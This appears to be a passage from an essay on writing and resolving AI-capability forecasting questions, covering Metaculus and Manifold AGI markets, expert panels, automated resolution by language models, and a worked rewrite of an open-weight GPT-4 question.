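Montezuma's Revenge looks like a trivial pathway. Companies that build language models have little commercial reason to train them on an Atari game from 1984, so the date of "weakly general AI" may depend on when somebody decides to run the test. A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet on no because of this game and the requirement for a unified system. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), a harder version that allows less than 30 minutes for learning, was still open in May 2025.

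The first two forecasts below come from Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and the others from later copies of Metaculus' pages.

| Date of forecast | Median date for weakly general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | About 31 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 30 months |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | About 22 months |
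| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Almost 24 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

Models improved greatly from July 2023 to October 2025, yet the median forecast date moved 21 months later. Forecasters may have become more pessimistic about AI, but they may also have read the resolution criteria more closely or doubted that anyone would test the Atari game. The forecast alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

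In Metaculus' latest forecast for the weak question, on 26 October 2026, the middle half ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasts may have been out of date. But Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the rules of Metaculus' stronger AGI question, resolves to the date on which a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if the judgement comes later. If the weak question works the same way, some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists and that nobody has ruled on it.

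The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by a system's developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. The vote lets the question resolve without a test result, but it also makes the forecast partly a prediction of how three people will judge the evidence.

Stronger criteria don't remove the doubt about whether a system that meets them is AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether the Metaculus question will resolve because of a system that the market's writer wouldn't call AGI. Traders put the probability at 76%, though the market was very small.

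### Can a panel decide instead?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question about the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel of AI experts and forecasters will agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

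The median expert gave an 80% probability that AI will outperform top professionals in every occupation. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) in 2047. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in November 2030. Part of this gap of almost 20 years must come from the definitions, since a system can pass Metaculus' tests without outperforming top professionals in every occupation.

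A panel can weigh evidence that the question writer didn't foresee, but a forecast of its verdict isn't a forecast of the event. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, illustrates this with another of the institute's questions, about whether AI progress by 2030 will be "rapid". Suppose a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think that the panel would call progress rapid 90% of the time if it were, and 20% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the panel says "rapid" is then

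0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

The institute had reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, although the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid". It corrected the wording after the criticism. It also defended asking about the panel, arguing that researchers can score such a forecast later and that a panel's view is more trustworthy than one expert's. titotal agreed that scoreable questions are useful but recommended also asking people directly what they expect.

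Forecasters must also accept the panel. The "weak AGI" market on Manifold relied on agreement among "industry experts", and a trader declined to bet because such experts "are biased". Naming the judges in advance lets forecasters decide whether to trust them, though it doesn't make the judges impartial. An active judge can make even loose criteria work. The market on surpassing ChatGPT let its writer fall back on popularity, benchmarks or an expert's opinion. The writer kept explaining how they read the rules, and the market resolved no on its deadline, 31 December 2024.

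### Can language models resolve questions?

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to both write and resolve 1,499 questions. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question separately. Claude Opus 4.5 served as the tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

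A human expert then resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random. The automated system had made four errors: one false yes, one false no, and two answers to questions it should have annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. They work for FutureSearch, which develops this kind of software, and they hired the one expert who did the check, so an independent test would be useful.

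They also estimate that 3.9% of their questions needed to be annulled, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. But their interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rates could be equal. All their questions were also due to resolve within three months, so sources had less time to disappear.

Despite its low error rate, the system annuls too few questions. The expert found three questions in the sample that needed annulment, and the system caught only one. Across all 1,499 questions, it annulled five, while an annulment rate of 3.9% would mean about 58. Without the tiebreaker, it would have annulled none. Because it almost always finds an answer, it is poorly suited to resolving a capability-threshold question when the deciding benchmark score doesn't exist.

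The agents also had trouble with pages that need clicks or searches, with long documents, and with proving that an obscure event hadn't happened. To check what a government website had listed before a deadline, Gemini 3 Pro relied on the current page, while Opus 4.5 sometimes found archived copies from the right period. Questions about a leaderboard on a certain date also need to be checked against the page as it was then. A person with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to check a question, so a platform can easily have someone check a question that many people have bet on.

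### A rewritten question

The version below is one way someone could have rewritten "Will an open-weight model reach GPT-4 level by the end of 2024?" at the start of that year.

The question "Will an open-weight model match the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on MMLU and Chatbot Arena by the end of 2024?" can be written to resolve yes if one model released by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2024 meets all the following conditions, and no otherwise. Anyone must be able to download the model's full parameters from its developer free of charge, at least for research. The developer doesn't have to publish code or training data, but leaked models don't count. The model must score at least 85.3% on MMLU's 14,042 test questions, with the original answer key, five solved examples, one attempt per question, and no chain of thought or tools. GPT-4's score is fixed at the 86.4% that OpenAI published in March 2023,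 and at 85.3% the 95% interval for the difference excludes a shortfall of two points or more. The model's score is the median of the results that organisations independent of the developer have obtained in this format and published with their prompts by 31 January 2025. If there are none, the developer's own score in this format counts, and a model with no such score doesn't qualify. On Chatbot Arena's overall leaderboard without style control, at 12:00 UTC on 31 January 2025, the lower end of the model's 95% interval must be no more than 20 points below the rating of gpt-4-0314. A model that is not on the leaderboard doesn't qualify. If the leaderboard is unavailable or no longer lists gpt-4-0314, the latest archived copy from December 2024 or January 2025 that lists it counts, and if no such copy exists, the question is annulled. A model is also excluded if, by 31 January 2025, its developer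 has said that it trained the model on MMLU's test questions, or a published study has found that the model scores at least five points lower on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A result exactly on a threshold counts as a match, and revisions published after 31 January 2025 don't change the answer. If the question's writer has not resolved it by 14 February 2025, three people named in the question in advance decide by majority whether a model meets the conditions, not whether it seems as good as GPT-4.

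Llama 3.1-405B, which had a higher Arena rating than GPT-4, would probably have resolved the question as yes. But Meta's headline MMLU score used chain of thought, so someone would have had to report a score with five solved examples. The 13-billion-parameter model that researchers trained on paraphrased test questions scored high enough for condition 2, but condition 5 would have excluded it because its developers had said how they trained it. It would almost certainly also have failed condition 4.

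The rewrite still leaves several things to judgement:

- The judge must decide whether a new test is really of the same kind and difficulty as MMLU.
- A tester may have business ties to the developer, and a licence may exclude some countries or companies. The words "independent" and "anyone" don't settle every such case.
- OpenAI measured the 86.4% on GPT-4's base model, while Arena's users voted on the fine-tuned one. The question treats the two as a single reference version.
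- The margins of two points and 20 rating points are choices. A stricter writer could set both to zero.
- Someone who wants to know about programming or dangerous chemistry would need a different yardstick.
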